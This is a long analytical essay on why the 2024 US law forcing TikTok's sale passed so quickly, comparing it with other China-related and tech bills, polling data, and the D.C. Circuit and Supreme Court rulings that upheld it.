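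TikTok did not belong to the main technology trade associations, so it had no established group to organise a defence. Congress shelved the online piracy bills SOPA and PIPA in 2012 after a mass protest by internet users, which large American websites joined because the bills threatened them too. The TikTok bill, by contrast, named one foreign-owned company, and its American competitors could see that they would not be the next target.

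### Civil liberties groups changed some votes

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies moved about as fast as they could. On 6 March, the day after the bill was introduced, they sent the committee a letter, ACLU's *Coalition Letter Opposing H.R. 7521* (2024), arguing that the bill would violate the First Amendment. On 12 March, the day before the floor vote, the Knight Institute (2024), which works on free speech law, and 23 other organisations sent a second letter to the whole House. The Independent's *TikTok ban ‘must be stopped’ to protect free speech* reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, ran its own public campaign.

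Unlike TikTok's callers, these groups can point to a named member who changed his vote. Nadler found one of the coalition's letters "very persuasive" and voted no. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also voted no, saying that Americans did not trust their government to decide what information they could see. His committee had received classified briefings on TikTok, so his vote showed that a member could hear the secret evidence and still reject the remedy.

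The 65 votes against the bill were far too few to stop it. The coalition relied on letters about constitutional principle, while the Justice Department phoned Democrats to argue for the bill. Members with doubts could vote yes and leave the constitutional question to the courts.

The groups also asked Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law instead. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who joined TikTok creators in a protest outside the Capitol on 12 March, pointed out that data brokers could still sell Americans' information to foreign governments. The House answered with the separate bill on data brokers, which took away one of the opponents' better arguments without imposing general privacy rules on American companies.

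In April the ACLU told members of Congress that it would "score" their votes, meaning it would count them in its ratings of each member. The threat had little visible effect on the House vote of 20 April.

### Trump objected but did not press members

Trump had tried to force TikTok's sale in 2020, but on 7 March 2024 he wrote on Truth Social that getting rid of TikTok would double the business of Facebook, which he called an "Enemy of the People". He was about to become the Republican presidential nominee, so his opposition seemed to threaten a bill that needed Republican votes.

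Trump's opposition had little effect because he never lobbied members of Congress. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist who supported the bill, told The Dispatch that if Trump had wanted to kill it, he would have treated it like the border security negotiations. Republicans had dropped a border deal the month before, after Trump pressed them to. Matt Gaetz of Florida, one of the few House Republicans who voted against the TikTok bill, had urged Biden in 2023 to "blow up TikTok" but now called the bill overbroad. Senator Josh Hawley, a Trump ally, said publicly that Trump had been right the first time, when he tried to ban TikTok.

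There are several theories about why Trump reversed his position. The best known concerns Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm, Susquehanna International Group, is an investor in TikTok. According to this theory, Yass offered to fund Trump's campaign if Trump changed his position. Yass's spokesman denied it and said Yass had never donated to Trump. Other Republicans thought Trump was worried about Facebook's power or saw a chance to turn young voters against Biden. Trump could have had more than one of these motives, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

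Yass's donations did not produce much opposition in Congress either. His spokesman gave The Dispatch a list of 10 senators and 23 representatives who had taken his money and voted for the TikTok law, more than the number of recipients who opposed it. Yass also funded the Club for Growth, a conservative group that spends heavily on elections and had long backed Ted Cruz of Texas. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, so the bill's supporters worried about him as well as Cantwell. Congress passed the bill as part of the foreign aid package, so they never learned whether he would have resisted it.

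### What the public thought

The most useful evidence on public opinion comes from Pew Research Center, which asked the same question four times: "Would you support or oppose the U.S. government banning TikTok?" Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) contains this wording and a "not sure" option.

Half of U.S. adults supported a ban in the first round of polling, according to *By more than two-to-one, Americans support U.S. government banning TikTok* (Pew Research Center, 2023). *A declining share of adults, and few teens* (Pew Research Center, 2023) reported that support had dropped 12 points by the autumn. Support fell further after the law passed, according to *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (McClain and Dawson, 2024), and changed little after that, according to *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025).

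| Survey dates | Adults surveyed | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among TikTok users | Support among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 March 2023 | 3,576 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 19% | 60% |
| 25 September–1 October 2023 | 8,842 | 38% | 27% | 35% | 16% | 47% |
| 15 July–4 August 2024 | 10,658 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| 24 February–2 March 2025 | 5,123 | 34% | 32% | 33% | 12% | 45% |

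Users never liked the idea of a ban, so most of the decline in support came from people who did not use the app, many of whom became unsure. Pew surveyed teenagers separately in autumn 2023 and found that 18 per cent supported a ban and 50 per cent opposed it. Teenagers were among TikTok's most committed users, but most of them could not vote.

Pew did not poll on a TikTok ban between October 2023 and July 2024, the period in which Congress acted, but other pollsters did, using different questions. In January 2024, AP-NORC's *Most adults support banning TikTok on government devices* (2024) found the public split on a nationwide ban, and PBS's *Americans divided on TikTok ban as Biden campaign joins the app* (2024) reported that nearly a third of respondents chose neither side. In the week after the House vote, YouGov asked about a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owners sold it,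 which is close to what the House had passed. Fox News asked registered voters about a simple ban. At the end of April, ABC News/Ipsos' *More Support than Oppose a TikTok Ban* (2024) covered both a forced sale and a ban if no sale took place, while Ipsos (2024) asked about a ban in a separate poll for Reuters.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
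| AP-NORC | 25–29 January | 1,152 adults | Nationwide ban | 31% | 35% |
| YouGov | 16–19 March | 1,682 adult citizens | Ban unless sold | 49% | 28% |
| Fox News | 22–25 March | 1,094 registered voters | Government ban | 47% | 46% |
| ABC News/Ipsos | 25–30 April | 2,260 adults | Forced sale | 51% | 46% |
| ABC News/Ipsos | 25–30 April | 2,260 adults | Ban if not sold | 53% | 44% |
| Ipsos | 29–30 April | 1,022 adults | Ban on use in the United States | 50% | 32% |

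Poll results depended a good deal on the wording. Support for a ban was higher in the ABC News/Ipsos poll than in AP-NORC's. ABC News/Ipsos first told respondents about critics' fears of Chinese data collection and misinformation, along with TikTok's denial, and did not offer a "not sure" answer. AP-NORC let people say they neither favoured nor opposed a ban. In a May 2024 Navigator Research poll, a plurality opposed a ban, but nearly half supported one after the pollsters explained it.

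The ABC News/Ipsos poll also shows why TikTok's huge audience gave it so little political protection. People who used the app often were 12 per cent of adults, and 84 per cent of them opposed a ban if no sale took place. People who never used it were 66 per cent of adults, and 63 per cent of them supported one:

Frequent users against a ban: 12% × 84% = 10% of adults

Non-users in favour of a ban: 66% × 63% = 42% of adults

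The second group was about four times as large. Its members probably cared less, and a small, committed minority often defeats a large, mildly interested majority. But here many of the most committed people were too young to vote, and the rest had only days to reach members of Congress.

Congress sided with the larger share of the public in passing a sale-or-ban law, but support for a ban had been falling for a year when the House voted. The House was also far more united than the public, with 84 per cent of members who voted yes or no supporting the bill, compared with about half of adults. If Congress had been ahead of public opinion, support should have risen after the law passed, but Pew's later surveys found no such rise.

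Trump did not turn Republican voters against the bill in time to matter. In the YouGov poll, taken more than a week after his post, 66 per cent of Republicans approved of the sale-or-ban law, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats. Pew found that Republican support for a ban fell from 50 per cent in autumn 2023 to 42 per cent the next summer. But support had already fallen by 10 points before he spoke up, so he may only have reinforced an existing decline.

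### A deadline after the election

Democrats had more reason than Republicans to worry about angry users. In the Fox News poll, 59 per cent of voters under 30 used TikTok and 61 per cent of that age group opposed a ban. Biden needed those voters, and his campaign had joined the app in February. But on 8 March, the day after the calls, he promised to sign the bill. Later that month Vice President Kamala Harris said in a television interview that the administration did not intend to ban TikTok and was concerned about its owner.

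The longer deadline in the April version made that position easier to hold, because members facing re-election could vote for the law and campaign until November without any constituent losing the app. The ACLU's *Oppose the Unconstitutional H.R. 8038 the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act* (2024) dismissed the extra time as "of no practical consequence". That was a fair point about TikTok's chances of arranging a sale, but it overlooked how the delay helped those members.

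Many voters did not expect to lose TikTok. In McClain and Dawson's survey, taken three months after Biden signed the law, half of adults thought a ban was unlikely and 31 per cent thought it likely. TikTok users were slightly more doubtful, with 54 per cent calling a ban unlikely. It is hard to punish a politician for a loss that has not happened and that most people affected do not expect.

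## Was the link to China enough to explain the speed?

The TikTok law's link to China, the usual explanation for its speed, gave Congress a reason to act, but other bills about Chinese technology moved much more slowly in the same years. The RESTRICT Act never reached a floor vote, and the BIOSECURE Act took almost two years even though its first House version had the same two lead sponsors as the TikTok bill. A bill's speed seems to have depended at least as much on what it would cost American companies, how much power it gave officials, and whether it was attached to a must-pass bill.

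### The same threat in a broader bill

Warner introduced the RESTRICT Act in the Senate on 7 March 2023 with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. Twenty-six senators and the White House supported it. Its backers had TikTok in mind, but the text did not name the app. The bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce review and block dealings in communications technology linked to any of six governments, including those of Cuba and Venezuela, if the secretary found an unacceptable risk to national security.

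Critics objected mainly to how much discretion this gave officials. Anyone who broke an order could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the criminal penalties went up to 20 years in prison. Some critics thought the wording could cover a person who used a virtual private network to reach a banned app. Warner's office replied that the bill was meant for companies engaged in sabotage or subversion, but its text did not include that limit.

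Hawley and Vance both wanted to act against TikTok, but they opposed the RESTRICT Act because of its text. Their opposition is good evidence that the link to China was not enough by itself to pass a bill. The RESTRICT Act lapsed in January 2025, after nearly 22 months.

The TikTok law avoided most of these objections. It named its first target, set a fixed list of countries and protected users from penalties. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson had said the RESTRICT Act would bring "flat out totalitarianism", and The Dispatch reports that he also attacked the narrower TikTok bill as censorship. But he had far fewer allies in Congress the second time.

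The two bills also differed in other ways. The RESTRICT Act began in the Senate, where floor time is scarce, and Congress never attached it to a must-pass bill. Its breadth is the best-documented reason it failed, but it may not be the only one.

### A rule for American data brokers

The data broker bill, H.R. 7520, moved as fast as the TikTok bill and met almost no resistance. McMorris Rodgers and Pallone introduced it on 5 March 2024, the same day as the TikTok bill. Communications Daily reported that they planned a floor vote for the week after the TikTok vote, and the House passed the bill 414 to 0 on 20 March. House leaders then put it into the same foreign aid package as the TikTok bill, so it also became law after 50 days. It was still in force in December 2026.

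The law bans data brokers from selling sensitive data to the four adversary countries or to companies those countries control. A data broker here means a company that sells information it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, enforces the ban.

This law regulates American companies, so a bill did not need a foreign-owned target to move quickly. But the data brokers lost only one group of customers and could keep selling the same data to everyone else, and the public did not lose an app. An industry that stands to lose a small part of its sales has little reason to fight a bill that members of Congress can describe as keeping data from China.

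### Almost two years for the BIOSECURE Act

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced the first House version of the BIOSECURE Act on 25 January 2024, 40 days before the TikTok bill. It would have stopped federal agencies from buying from certain Chinese biotechnology companies, or from contracting with firms that used those companies' equipment or services for federal work. In September 2024, the House voted 306 to 81 to pass a version that named five Chinese firms. Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, sponsored that version. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, led the Senate effort with Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican.

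A bill with a hostile state, named companies and a large House majority might have been expected to follow the TikTok bill into law within months. Instead, as Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) recounts, it failed as a standalone measure and also missed that year's defence bill. The Senate added a version to the next defence bill on 9 October 2025, according to the National Law Review, and Trump signed it on 18 December. Counting from the first House version:

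25 January 2024 to 18 December 2025 = 693 days

693 ÷ 50 = about 14 times as long as the TikTok law

The difference probably lies in who would have borne the burden. American drug companies hire firms such as WuXi AppTec, one of the five, to develop and manufacture medicines. Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025) warned that companies dealing with listed suppliers would lose federal contracts and grants if they did not comply. A drug company cannot replace a manufacturer as easily as Apple can remove an app from its store.

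Congress responded by making the bill easier on these customers. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* describes a five-year grace period for existing contracts with companies that the government lists later. The final text names no companies and relies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and a separate process led by the White House budget office, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) notes that the central ban on federal contracts and funding stayed the same in every version. Much of the bargaining was therefore about which firms the ban would cover and how long their customers would have to adjust.

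Removing the names moved the argument from Congress to the agencies. Serebrov reported in *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'* that the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list on 8 June 2026, and that the company called the decision baseless and promised to contest it. The budget office's list was due by December 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025).

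The executive branch acted against BGI Group, one of the original five targets, faster than Congress had. In October 2026 the administration announced that it would block imports from BGI and two affiliates over alleged forced labour, starting the next day. BGI denied the allegations (Tang, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*). Officials already had the legal power to stop those goods, but courts had found in 2020 that they lacked such power over TikTok.

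### Popular bills against American companies

Broad support was not enough to make the Kids Online Safety Act law. The bill, which would impose large costs on American technology companies, was first introduced by Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, in February 2022. It would give social media platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger children's bill, but the House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

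The sponsors tried again, and a Senate committee unanimously approved the new version on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected, as he had to Hawley's TikTok ban in 2023. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) also describes pushback from free-speech advocates and the technology industry.

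The House had by then passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, which asks platforms only for "reasonable policies" against certain harms. Its history is a useful check on the idea that the House hurries only when China is involved. The Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, and Pallone announced a compromise text in the last full week of June 2026. The House passed it the following Monday under suspension of the rules, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The margin was narrow:

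267 for + 117 against = 384 members voting

384 × 2/3 = 256 votes needed

That left 11 votes to spare, compared with 74 for the TikTok bill, but the House took about as long in both cases once its leaders had agreed on a text. The Senate was the obstacle. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate". In October, the two chambers still disagreed about the duty of care.

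The American Privacy Rights Act had the most powerful sponsors of any of these bills. McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell, who chaired the House and Senate committees responsible for it, published a draft on 7 April 2024, while Cantwell's committee was still holding the TikTok bill. The privacy bill would have given Americans national rights over their personal data, replaced many state privacy laws and let individuals sue companies. McMorris Rodgers called off the full House committee's vote in June after House Republican leaders opposed the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

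The chair who had won a 50–0 vote on TikTok in March could not get a vote on a privacy bill in June. The privacy bill would have imposed costs on thousands of American businesses and taken powers from states, and lawmakers had no quick way to settle the disputes over either.

House Republicans proposed a successor in 2026, the SECURE Data Act, sponsored by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. At a hearing in June, Guthrie said the United States was "competing with China to regulate", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Democrats still objected that the bill would override stronger state laws. Mentioning China did not change how the bill would affect laws in California or Maryland, so Democrats had no reason to drop the objection.

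| Bill | Lead sponsors | Separate floor votes | Time taken | Who would have paid | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT Act | Warner, Thune | None | Lapsed after nearly 22 months | Hard to tell in advance, since officials would choose the targets | Not law |
| H.R. 7520, data brokers | McMorris Rodgers, Pallone | House 414–0 | 50 days | American data brokers, on sales to four countries | In force |
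| BIOSECURE Act | Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi; later Wenstrup, Peters and Hagerty | House 306–81 | 693 days | Chinese biotechnology firms and their American customers | Enacted, with the budget office's list due that month |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blumenthal, Blackburn | Senate 91–3, in 2024 | Nearly five years so far | Social media companies, mostly American | Not law |
| American Privacy Rights Act | McMorris Rodgers, Cantwell | None | Lapsed after nine months | American businesses that hold personal data | Not law; nor is its successor |

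### Did the war in Gaza revive the bill?

A rival explanation is that Congress acted because of what Americans were watching on TikTok after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Gallagher, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has partly endorsed this explanation. He had left Congress for the software company Palantir by February 2025, when Warner urged him on a panel at the Munich Security Conference to tell the "real story". Tubefilter's *TikTok ban architects say criticism of Israel got the law passed* (2025) quotes his answer. He said the sponsors had bipartisan agreement and the executive branch's support, "but the bill was still dead until October 7th". Then, he said, people began to see antisemitic content on the app, "and our bill had legs again".

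Within a month of the attack, Gallagher was already publicly linking TikTok to young Americans' views of Hamas, as the House China Select Committee's *Chairman Gallagher on the Overwhelming Support for Hamas on TikTok* (2023) shows. Other people close to the bill agree that the war mattered. Sobolik told The Dispatch that the reaction to the attack "set a fire under a lot of members in the House". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said in December 2023 that the spread of anti-Israel content had overcome his reluctance to support a ban. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, later gave the number of posts about Palestinians as a reason for the "overwhelming support" in Congress.

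Klippenstein goes further in *TikTok Ban Fueled by Israel, Not China*, concluding that Chinese ownership was never the driving force. He obtained a State Department memo recording that a senior Israeli diplomat blamed TikTok's algorithm for turning young people against Israel. The memo is evidence of what Israeli officials told the Biden administration, but it does not establish that they persuaded members of Congress.

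This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the chronology that Krishnamoorthi and the other drafters gave, in which their talks began about seven months before the attack. Gallagher's account also differs slightly from the record. He said that the sponsors already had the executive branch on their side, but the drafters brought in the Justice Department only in November. He may have been thinking of the White House's earlier support for the RESTRICT Act or its general wish for a law.

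Gallagher gave other causes in the same talk, including espionage, propaganda, Warner's work and TikTok's mistake in prompting users to call Congress. The Supreme Court had upheld the law a month earlier, so he could speak more freely about motives than while the case was pending.

Krishnamoorthi connected Gaza to China by treating the war content on TikTok as a sign that Beijing might be shaping the feed. He told The Dispatch that the popularity on TikTok of a letter by Osama bin Laden was "not organic", and that classified reports had strengthened his views. The public evidence that Beijing was shaping the war content was weak. The Dispatch cites a study by the Network Contagion Research Institute and Rutgers University that found much less pro-Israel material on TikTok than on Instagram, but that gap may reflect TikTok's younger users, since young Americans were already less sympathetic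 to Israel. The study found even wider gaps on Taiwan, Tiananmen Square and Hong Kong, which are better grounds for suspicion because Beijing censors those subjects at home.

The comparison bills are also evidence that the war does not fully explain the speed. The RESTRICT Act, which could have been used against TikTok, was still pending in October 2023, but anger over Gaza did not revive it. The House passed the data broker bill unanimously even though the bill had nothing to do with the war.

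Anger over the war most plausibly won votes for an effort that was already under way. Nobody can say how many, or whether the bill would have failed without them. The war also helped the bill for a reason unrelated to TikTok's content: it created demand for aid to Israel, which became part of the package that carried the bill through the Senate.

### What made the difference: six conditions

These cases suggest six conditions that may account for the TikTok law's speed. They do not all have equal support.

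The best-supported condition is attachment to a must-pass bill. All three measures that became law were attached to one, and none of the three that stalled were. A large majority in one chamber was not enough, since the BIOSECURE Act won 306 votes in the House and the Kids Online Safety Act won 91 in the Senate, but neither passed the other chamber. For a contested bill, attachment looks necessary. Its importance is easy to overstate, though. Leaders prefer to attach measures that will not lose them votes, so attachment is partly a sign that the hard bargaining is already over.

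Bills aimed at American companies can also advance this way. In November 2026 the Senate's defence bill included a proposal by Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The proposal had not yet become law, but it had got further by that route than the broader duty of care had.

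Speed probably also required a short, narrow text. The TikTok and data broker bills each prohibited a specific kind of dealing. The RESTRICT Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and the privacy bill all left large questions to officials, courts or the states, and each question gave someone a reason to object. But a narrow text was not enough, since the BIOSECURE Act was fairly narrow and still took 693 days.

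The third condition, that costs fall mainly on a foreign firm, was helpful but needs restating, because the data broker law put its costs on American companies and still passed in 50 days. Laws like these seem to pass quickly when no well-organised American industry stands to lose much. Targeting foreign firms is one way to achieve that, but it can fail when American companies depend on those firms, as the BIOSECURE Act shows.

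Advance agreement with the executive branch helped. White House endorsement alone achieved little for the RESTRICT Act. For the TikTok bill, the Justice Department also worked on the text and phoned doubtful Democrats. There is too little public evidence about how the other bills were drafted to call this involvement necessary.

Naming a foreign-owned target helped the TikTok bill because it spared Congress an argument about which companies officials might choose. But naming a target was not necessary, since the data broker law named no company and the BIOSECURE Act passed only after Congress removed the names.

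Public evidence seems to have had little to do with speed. The TikTok bill's sponsors could point to a 2022 BuzzFeed News report that people in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data, but supporters of the RESTRICT Act could cite the same report. Advocates of children's online safety had years of hearings and the testimony of bereaved parents, and their bill still stalled. Secret evidence won over neither Himes nor Jacobs, who said after a classified briefing in March 2024 that nothing she had heard was unique to TikTok.

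Six bills cannot prove much about six conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and six bills can illustrate at most six of them. The two fastest laws are also nearly a single case, because the same committee approved them and they passed in the same package. The TikTok law's success is not an independent test of the conditions, because they come partly from that law.

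## Why did the Supreme Court uphold the law?

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because it accepted that Congress wanted to keep Americans' personal data away from China, a purpose unrelated to what people say on TikTok. That allowed the Court to use the test that is easier for the government to pass of the two for laws that burden speech. No justice dissented. Six weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the law under the harder test. The law's sponsors had prepared for a court challenge, and several of their drafting choices helped the government win.

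### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but courts uphold some laws that affect speech. They first ask whether the law is content-based, because the answer usually decides which test applies. A law is content-based on its face if its text singles out a topic or message, as a ban on picketing homes does if it exempts labour disputes. A law can also be content-based in its purpose, if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or adopted it because it disliked the message.

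| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws | Content-based laws | Content-neutral laws that burden speech |
| The government's interest | Compelling | Important, and unrelated to suppressing speech |
| How closely the law must fit | It must be the least restrictive way to serve the interest | It must not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Starting point | Courts presume the law unconstitutional | Courts make no such presumption |

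The rule on gentler alternatives mattered most to TikTok. Under strict scrutiny, the company could win by showing that a gentler measure, such as Project Texas, would protect Americans about as well as a sale. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court can uphold the law even if it accepts that a gentler measure would be adequate.

Some laws face neither First Amendment test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let officials close an adult bookshop where prostitution took place. The First Amendment did not protect the shop, because the health law behind the closure had nothing to do with selling books. The government asked the courts to treat the TikTok law the same way.

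### The D.C. Circuit assumed the harder test

The D.C. Circuit (2024) heard three petitions together, from TikTok and ByteDance, a group of TikTok creators, and a non-profit that used the app. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress had sent all challenges straight to this court, so there was no trial and the parties presented their evidence to appeal judges. TikTok asked the court to appoint a special master to sort out disputed facts. The judges decided the case without one because they thought the two sides disagreed about judgement, not facts. For example, nobody disputed that Oracle could complete a first review of TikTok's source code within 180 days, but the government doubted that the review would catch enough. A trial judge might have let TikTok question the officials who held that doubt.

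The judges rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment did not apply. TikTok Inc. is an American company operating in America, so it has First Amendment rights that foreign organisations operating abroad do not. Choosing which videos to show people is a form of speech, and the law singled the company out.

The judges found it harder to say which test applied. The government's worry about data was plainly content-neutral. Its worry about manipulation did refer to content, since officials feared that Beijing would promote or bury material on particular subjects, likely including Taiwan, according to their filings. No Supreme Court precedent settled whether such a worry made a law content-based. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the main opinion, therefore assumed that strict scrutiny applied, because a law that passed that test would also pass the easier one.

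The court found each of the two worries compelling on its own. On data, it cited China's record of theft, including financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency and, almost certainly, health data on nearly 80 million from an insurer. The government did not have to wait for China to use TikTok in the same way.

The evidence on manipulation was weaker. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but it had evidence that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries in response to Chinese demands. The judges also noted that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. They let the government act on a prediction, which is unusual under a test that presumes a law unconstitutional. They justified this by the deference courts give to the political branches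 on national security.

Creators on TikTok proposed milder remedies, such as making the company disclose more or having the government answer Chinese propaganda with its own speech. Ginsburg replied that neither helps against manipulation that nobody can detect. He also argued that Project Texas, TikTok's own proposal, would have raised First Amendment problems of its own, because the government would have supervised a major communications platform and had the power to shut it down. A sale would leave the government with no continuing role.

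TikTok also argued that Congress had left alone other companies that collect large amounts of data. The court answered that Congress could address the most pressing case first. It found evidence of good faith in the law's general power to designate other apps and in the data broker law. These measures had little effect on TikTok, but they helped the government defend the provisions that targeted it.

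### Punishment, unequal treatment and lost property

TikTok made three further claims, and the D.C. Circuit rejected them all.

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws by which a legislature punishes a particular person without a trial. Congress had named TikTok, so the question was whether the law punished the company. The court held that it did not, because ByteDance could sell the business instead of losing it, and because TikTok could return to the American market whenever it was sold. The court compared the law to older rules that kept companies out of particular lines of business.

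Equal protection means the government needs a good reason to treat similar people or companies differently. TikTok pointed out that the law would apply to any other app only after a public notice and a report to Congress. The court replied that the risks were specific to TikTok, and that in some ways the company had received more process, including years of negotiations with the executive branch, than the law gives anyone else.

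The takings claim relied on the rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. A regulation can count as a taking if it deprives the owner of all economically beneficial use of the property. TikTok said the law would do that because a sale was impossible. The court answered that TikTok still had code, users and a brand to offer a buyer. The main obstacle to selling the algorithm was a Chinese export restriction, and the judges refused to let an adversary use its own law to defeat an American one.

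The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the First Amendment question, so it left these three rulings in place. They should matter to anyone drafting a law against a named company. All three depended heavily on the option to sell, and an outright ban would have been harder to defend.

### Thirty-two days at the Supreme Court

The D.C. Circuit ruled on 6 December, 44 days before the prohibitions were due to take effect. On 16 December TikTok and the creators asked the Supreme Court to block the law while they appealed. In *Firebaugh v. Garland* (2024), the creators argued that the United States has a tradition of letting Americans speak and listen even when foreign adversaries are involved.

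Two days later, on 18 December, the Court treated the requests as petitions for certiorari, the formal way of asking it to review a case, and granted them. The parties finished their written arguments on 3 January, and the justices heard the case on 10 January. They ruled on 17 January:

16 December to 17 January = 32 days from application to decision

10 January to 17 January = 7 days from argument to decision

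The Court ruled quickly because of the deadline Congress had set. The deadline probably helped the government, because any justice with doubts had only a week after the hearing to decide whether to strike down a national security law.

### How the Court reasoned

The Supreme Court first assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law. The law regulated who could own TikTok, and the challengers could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct rule about speech. But an effective ban on an app with 170 million American users clearly burdened what those users could say and see. The justices did not need to settle the question in a hurry because the government would win either way.

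The Court next held that the law was content-neutral on its face. TikTok could avoid the ban only by changing its owner, not by changing its videos or moderation rules. TikTok's best counterargument was that the law excludes apps that mainly carry product, business or travel reviews, and an exemption for certain subjects looks like a rule about content. But the exclusion limits only the general designation power, and Congress had named TikTok separately, so the Court said the exclusion was irrelevant to this case. If Congress had used a single definition for every app, TikTok would have had a much stronger argument for strict scrutiny.

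The law's stated aim of protecting users' data was also content-neutral. China's access to users' phone contacts would worry officials equally whether people posted recipes or political speeches.

Courts distrust laws that single out one speaker, because a government can silence a message by targeting the people who express it. But the Court has allowed different treatment when a special characteristic of the speaker justifies it. TikTok qualified because a foreign adversary could exploit its control over the company, and the company held sensitive data on an enormous number of Americans. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny rather than strict scrutiny, even though the law named TikTok.

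TikTok disputed how likely China was to demand this data, but not that the government had an important interest in keeping it from China. The justices deferred to Congress on the likelihood because Congress has to make predictions before all the evidence is in. They asked only whether the prediction was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and they found that China's long effort to build datasets on Americans was enough. They gave Congress more deference because the law concerned national security, where information is hard to obtain.

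The challengers listed gentler options, including disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and the Project Texas agreement. The Court did not decide whether any of these would have worked. Under the test it applied, Congress may choose among reasonable measures, as long as the one it picks is not substantially broader than necessary. The TikTok law met that standard because it imposed a conditional ban, which would end once a sale cut off China's access.

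### The second motive

The hardest part of the case was Congress's fear of manipulation. TikTok argued that this motive was about content and tainted the whole law, even if the worry about data was genuine. The Court had never decided which test applies to a law with both content-neutral and content-based motives, and it didn't decide here. It assumed that the fear of manipulation was content-based, but concluded that Congress would have passed the same law to protect data alone.

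The justices gave three reasons. The House committee's report on the bill dealt overwhelmingly with data. No legislator seemed to have disputed the security risks of TikTok's data collection. Congress had also passed the law with large majorities from both parties, which made the justices wary of questioning its motives.

The first reason is fairly strong. The committee had listed five years of official actions and warnings about TikTok, which a court could check. The other two are weaker. Sara Jacobs had said after a classified briefing that nothing she heard was unique to TikTok, which comes close to disputing the case for singling it out. The Court cited the House vote of March 2024 and the Senate vote of April as evidence of bipartisan support, but the Senate was voting on a foreign aid package that included the bill, and neither vote shows why members supported it.

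TikTok also argued that Congress cared about more than data, because the law's definition of a qualified divestiture bars a buyer from cooperating with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. The government replied that ByteDance trains the algorithm in China on data about its users, so cooperating on it would mean sending Americans' data there. The Court accepted this explanation. It is plausible, though the sponsors plainly also wanted Beijing to lose its influence over the feed.

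### What the public record was worth

The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both said that they had decided the case on the public record, without relying on classified material that the government had filed and TikTok's lawyers could not see.

Public evidence mattered much more in court than it had in Congress. The House report, the presidential orders of 2020 and TikTok's own privacy policy gave the judges enough evidence to decide the case. The abandoned talks over Project Texas, in which TikTok had cooperated in 2021 and 2022, also helped the government's case. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the years officials had spent on TikTok's proposals, because this showed that the government had not rushed to the harshest remedy.

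The House had left out the statement of security concerns that senators wanted in the text. TikTok argued that Congress had to make such findings when it aimed a law at one company. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the Constitution requires Congress to vote on a law but not to explain it.

### Where Sotomayor and Gorsuch differed

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with almost all of the Court's opinion but thought it should have said outright that the First Amendment applied. In her view, TikTok speaks by selecting and arranging videos, and the law stopped other companies from distributing them. She also thought the law interfered with creators' right to choose their publisher and prevented TikTok from working with ByteDance on its algorithm even after a sale.

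Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He was glad that the Court had not accepted the fear of manipulation as a justification for the law. He wrote that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" since newspapers also choose stories without explaining how. He also approved of the Court's refusal to consider secret evidence, but he had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral.

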